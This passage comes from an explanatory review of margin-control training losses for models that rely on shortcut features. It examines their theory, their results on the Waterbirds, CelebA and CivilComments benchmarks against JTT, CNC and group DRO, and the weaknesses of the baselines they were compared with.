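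They also prove that when the stable feature and the shortcut are both noisy and there are many faint noise features, enlarging the shortcut gives it no advantage, because its weight shrinks in proportion. The model still relies on the shortcut somewhat. If the shortcut matches the label 90% of the time and both features have a noise variance of 0.01, the stable feature contributes about 0.97 to the output and the shortcut about 0.02.

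### More weights than examples

Puli and colleagues note that margin control may not remove the shortcut when a model has more weights than training examples. Many classifiers then give equal margins, and some of them use the shortcut. The noise weights can exactly cancel any difference the shortcut creates between the groups on the training set.

The limit matters in practice even in the synthetic task. If plain gradient descent starts a linear model from zero and reaches equal margins, it ends at the equal-margin classifier with the smallest norm. Changing the training margins by r₁, …, rₙ through the noise weights requires weights with a squared norm of about Σrᵢ²/(d − n), which is small when d is large. For n = 1,000, d = 2,000, B = 10 and a common margin of 1, a rough calculation gives w_y ≈ 0.27 and B·w_z ≈ 0.58. This classifier would get only about a quarter of new leftover examples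 right, even though its training margins are equal. By the same calculation, the shortcut outweighs the stable feature once d passes roughly 1,450.

The choice among equal-margin classifiers then depends on the starting point, the optimiser and any penalty on the weights. Theorem 2 doesn't cover the overparameterized two-layer network either, so the theory doesn't yet explain the network's 100% accuracy in experiments.

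## Do the new losses work on real data, and what follows for the choice of training objective?

Commonly used networks have far more weights than training examples (ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights), so Theorem 2 doesn't cover them. Experiments are needed to determine whether margin control helps these networks.

### The tests

Puli and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on a large general collection of photographs and fine-tuned it on Waterbirds and CelebA. They also fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The shortcut in CivilComments is a mention of one of eight demographic identities, such as female or Muslim. Pairing each identity with each label gives 16 overlapping groups. Each result is the mean of two runs with different random seeds.

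In all three datasets, more than 75% of the examples belong to one class. A model trained to hold every margin near one value could therefore fit the common class first and end up predicting it for every example. To prevent this, the researchers gave each class its own temperature in σ-damp and σ-stitch, and its own target output in SD and marg-log. These versions of the losses push margins to be equal within each class, but not across classes.

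Ranganath and colleagues compared the losses with default-ERM and with two methods that train a second model to correct the first. One of these, *Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), trains an ordinary model for a few epochs, collects the training examples that model gets wrong, and trains a new model on data in which those examples are repeated many times. JTT works if the first model's mistakes are mostly exceptions to the shortcut. On Waterbirds, the worst group made up 1.2% of the training set but 19.1% of the mistakes.

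*Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) uses the first model's predictions as guesses at the shortcut. The method, CNC, trains a second network to represent two examples similarly if they share a class but got different predictions from the first model. It also pushes apart examples from different classes that got the same prediction. A waterbird on land thus ends up near a waterbird on water and far from a landbird on land.

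None of these methods needs group labels for the training set, but all of them have settings to choose. Researchers usually pick the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on a held-out validation set with group labels. Puli and colleagues added a harder test without group labels in validation, picking the settings with the best average of the two classes' accuracies. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, first with group labels in validation and then without.

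| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default-ERM | 70.8 / 69.1 | 72.8 / 57.5 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| JTT | 71.7 / 71.7 | 75.2 / 53.3 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| CNC | 68.0 / 60.0 | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| marg-log | 78.2 / 77.9 | 82.8 / 74.2 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| σ-damp | 78.6 / 74.8 | 79.4 / 70.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| SD | 80.5 / 78.7 | 81.4 / 70.3 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
| σ-stitch | 75.9 / 74.5 | 81.1 / 76.7 | 67.8 / 66.0 |

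All four margin-control losses beat default-ERM on every dataset, in both tests. Without group labels, they also beat JTT and CNC on every dataset. With group labels, the gain over default-ERM on CelebA is uncertain, because default-ERM's two runs had a standard deviation of 9.4 points, so they differed by at least 13 points, which is more than the gain. The gain on Waterbirds is more certain, because it was 5 to 10 points and default-ERM's standard deviation was only 2.4.

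Training with the new losses also takes no longer than with default-ERM. On one graphics card, an epoch with either took about 1 minute on Waterbirds, 20 on CelebA and 60 on CivilComments. JTT took 6, 80 and 120 minutes, and CNC took 8, 180 and 360.

### Choosing a model without group labels

Puli and colleagues argue that class labels should be enough to choose a model when the stable feature is perfect, because only a model that relies mainly on that feature can reach the highest validation accuracy. This is true in principle, but the difference in accuracy can be very small. Only about 6% of the blond people in CelebA are men, so if a model's accuracy on blond men fell by 30 points, its accuracy on the blond class would fall by less than 2 points, and the average of the two classes by less than 1. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) gives the same reason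 for its method's drop on CelebA when models were chosen by class accuracy.

Waterbirds is an easier test of this kind. Its makers split each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation images, so class accuracy there already reflects how well a model handles exceptions. This probably explains why most Waterbirds scores barely change when the group labels are removed.

Other researchers have confirmed how badly JTT does without group labels. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) chose models by worst-class accuracy. They report JTT scores of 71.2% on Waterbirds, 48.3% on CelebA and 51.0% on CivilComments, and default-ERM scores of 69.1%, 57.6% and 63.2%. Both sets of scores are close to those in the table. So the comparison without group labels, which is more favourable to margin control, also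 has the more reliable baselines.

### Weak baselines

The comparison with group labels is less convincing, because JTT and CNC scored much higher in their own papers. Liu and colleagues report 86.7% for JTT on Waterbirds, 81.1% on CelebA and 69.3% on CivilComments. Zhang and colleagues report 88.5%, 88.8% and 68.9% for CNC. By these figures, both methods beat every margin-control loss on Waterbirds, CNC also beats them on CelebA, and the results on CivilComments are nearly equal.

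Puli and colleagues attribute the gap for CNC to training settings. CNC's published Waterbirds score depends on a first model that relies heavily on the background, and in the published version that model's outputs matched the background 94.7% of the time. Getting such a model takes unusual settings, such as a weight decay of 1, which earlier work on the same dataset had identified. Puli and colleagues instead used the same learning rate and weight decay for both stages, and tried no weight decay above 0.1. This is a reasonable test of how CNC would do on a new dataset, but it doesn't measure how well CNC can do on Waterbirds.

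They give no such explanation for JTT, but their search range may help explain the gap. They trained JTT's first model on Waterbirds for 10, 20 or 30 epochs, while Liu and colleagues had found that 40 to 60 worked well and that accuracy dropped with too few. The two groups' search ranges also differed for other settings, so the number of epochs may not account for the whole gap. But an independent team that searched between 40 and 60 epochs got 85.6%.

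That team's results raise a bigger problem with default-ERM itself. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each one five times. Plain log-loss reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA. The Waterbirds figure is 5 points above the best margin-control result and about 15 above the default-ERM score in the table. They varied the batch size from 2 to 128 and trained on Waterbirds for up to 360 epochs, while Puli and colleagues kept the batch size at 128 and trained for 100 epochs. Margin control might also improve with a search this wide. Until someone tries it, the Waterbirds result shows only that the new losses beat log-loss under a narrow search.

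The original study also had more settings for SD than for default-ERM. Default-ERM had eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay, while SD had 96, because each of those eight was combined with 12 pairs of class targets.

In the sensitivity test on CelebA, the researchers compared the methods at each of the eight combinations. Default-ERM exceeded 60% worst-group accuracy at only two of them, while every margin-control loss exceeded 70% at all eight. The difference is large, but the comparison was uneven, because at each combination the researchers used group labels to pick the best class settings for the new losses, and default-ERM had no such settings to pick.

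### Class imbalance as another explanation

The class settings alone might explain part of the gain. According to Idrissi and colleagues' counts, 24% of the women and 2% of the men in CelebA's training images are blond. A classifier given only a person's gender would be most accurate if it always predicted "not blond", so its leftover group would be everyone with blond hair. In CivilComments, 16% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the others, so a classifier given only whether a comment mentions an identity would label every comment non-toxic. On both datasets, a model can therefore do badly in the worst group partly because it predicts the rare class too seldom.

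The shortcut still matters on CelebA, where an ordinary network trained by Liu and colleagues recognised 89.1% of blond women but only 47.2% of blond men. On CivilComments, however, balancing the classes may account for most of the improvement. When Idrissi and colleagues kept log-loss but sampled both classes equally often, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.3% to 67.5%. The margin-control losses raised it from 60.1% to between 67.8% and 69.9%. The original comparison doesn't include a run of class-balanced log-loss with the same search as the new losses, which would have separated the effect of balancing from that of the losses.

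### Where the benchmarks stand in 2026

Sagawa and colleagues built their versions of Waterbirds and CelebA for group DRO, a method that uses the group label of every training example and minimises the highest group loss. Its scores indicate what is possible when all the group labels are available. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, it scored 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 69.9% on CivilComments. The best margin-control losses are 11 points behind it on Waterbirds and 6 points behind on CelebA, and SD matches it on CivilComments.

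Part of the remaining gap on CelebA may come from wrong labels. Puli and colleagues trained a network with σ-damp on a subset of CelebA in which all four groups were the same size, so that gender no longer predicted hair colour. It reached 89% accuracy in the worst group. When they looked at its mistakes, they found many pictures of blond people labelled as not blond.

They single out two mislabelled pictures, a blond man labelled "not blond" and a woman without blond hair labelled "blond". If the people who labelled CelebA often made errors like these, gender would help predict the label even for a model that identified hair colour perfectly. The best predictor would then use gender, and CelebA wouldn't be a perception task. Two pictures can't establish such a pattern, but someone could check for it by relabelling a sample.

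Newer methods score well above these results, often with the same ResNet-50 and BERT. Gourabathina and colleagues leave an ordinarily trained network in place and learn a small correction to its outputs, along the directions where its errors concentrate. Without group labels, their method scores 90.1% on Waterbirds, 82.8% on CelebA and 71.6% on CivilComments, compared with the best margin-control scores of 78.7%, 76.7% and 67.8% in the corresponding test. Among methods that use group labels, *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) lists CPT, a 2024 method, at 93.5% on Waterbirds and 92.0% on CelebA.

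If correcting the outputs is enough, as the success of small corrections suggests, the network trained on log-loss must already have computed most of what it needs to recognise the bird, and mainly weighted it badly. One could then keep log-loss for most of the training and correct only the final decision.

Gourabathina and colleagues compare their method with 24 others, none of which is a margin-control loss. There seems to be no independent benchmark test of all four margin-control losses. The closest work is by Lim and colleagues, who argue that shortcuts can persist under SD, but they address only that one loss and rely mainly on theory for linear networks.

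### Learning rate and weight decay

Default-ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA varies by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay. Puli and colleagues suggest that this is because large values of both make training too unstable for margins to keep growing, which has much the same effect as a margin-control loss.

They base this on the loss curves of two runs. In the better run, accuracy peaked at epoch 13, when the average loss was about 0.4 for both the shortcut group and the leftover group, on training and test data. If every example had that loss, every margin would be about 0.7. In the other run, which used a lower learning rate, the leftover group had higher losses than the shortcut group, and therefore smaller margins.

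The curves fit the explanation, but two runs can't rule out others, such as less memorisation of the exceptions. Results elsewhere are mixed. In the synthetic task, weight decay brought the model up to chance level at best. On Waterbirds, the best log-loss run of Idrissi and colleagues used a weight decay of only 0.001 and lasted about 257 epochs, so strong decay and early stopping aren't essential there. Its batches of four images made each training step noisy, which might have limited margins in another way, but the researchers didn't measure margins. The learning rate may also matter for a different reason, since according to *Watch Your Step* (2026), Adam's bias towards large margins depends on how the rate changes during training.

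### Reweighting and subsampling

A common way to handle rare groups is to give their examples more weight in the loss. In a linear model on separable data, this doesn't change the final classifier, because each example sets the same condition on the max-margin solution whatever its weight. Subsampling discards examples from the common groups until all groups are the same size. This removes some of the conditions, so it can change the solution. Theorem 1 also no longer applies, because it requires the leftover group to be less than a tenth of the training set, and balancing makes it half.

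Idrissi and colleagues' experiments agree with this, even though deep networks aren't linear. They removed early stopping and allowed only weak weight decay, which lets training run closer to its limit. Averaged over four datasets, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points with group reweighting but by only 1.5 with group subsampling. Reweighting seems to help mainly when training stops before it reaches its final solution.

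Puli and colleagues warn that a model may overfit a small subsample, and a balanced subsample of Waterbirds has just 224 images. Yet Idrissi and colleagues reached 89.1% by training on one, more than with any other method they tried there. For someone who has group labels, discarding 95% of the data and keeping log-loss therefore gives a better result on Waterbirds than any published for margin control. Puli and colleagues leave for later work the question of whether margin control would add anything on a balanced subsample.

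### Other losses, and labels that the input doesn't determine

Theorem 1 is about the max-margin solution, so it applies to every loss that leads to that solution, including any with an exponential tail (one that shrinks exponentially as the margin grows). It doesn't cover losses with a polynomial tail, such as 1/(1 + aᴷ) for a margin a and some K > 0. Puli and colleagues suspect that these also favour shortcuts, but don't prove it.

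The difference is which examples keep influencing the weights. Under an exponential tail, an example with a margin of 20 has about 0.005% as much influence as one with a margin of 10, and the ratio keeps shrinking as training scales all the margins up. Under the polynomial loss with K = 1, doubling the margin cuts an example's influence to about a quarter, however large the margins become, so the shortcut group continues to influence the weights throughout training.

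A small calculation suggests that this could make matters worse. Take the synthetic task without its noise features, with 10% of the examples in the leftover group. The max-margin solution there ignores the shortcut. With K = 1, training should instead approach the direction that minimises

0.9/(w_y + B·w_z) + 0.1/(w_y − B·w_z)

for a fixed norm of w. If B is large, the norm hardly limits w_z, and the minimum is where w_y + B·w_z is three times w_y − B·w_z. The shortcut then contributes half as much to the output as the stable feature. This classifier still makes no errors, but it would have less room for noise. Replacing log-loss with another loss that always rewards larger margins is therefore no obvious cure.

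The remaining open case is a task in which no stable feature predicts the label perfectly. Even when the label is partly random, the best predictor ignores the shortcut if the shortcut adds no information about the label beyond what the stable feature provides. Puli and colleagues think CivilComments may be such a task, because people disagree about whether some comments are toxic. Equal margins are a doubtful goal here, because a classifier that uses only the stable feature and gives correctly labelled examples a margin of b will give wrongly labelled ones a margin of −b. It could make all the margins equal only by memorising the wrong labels.
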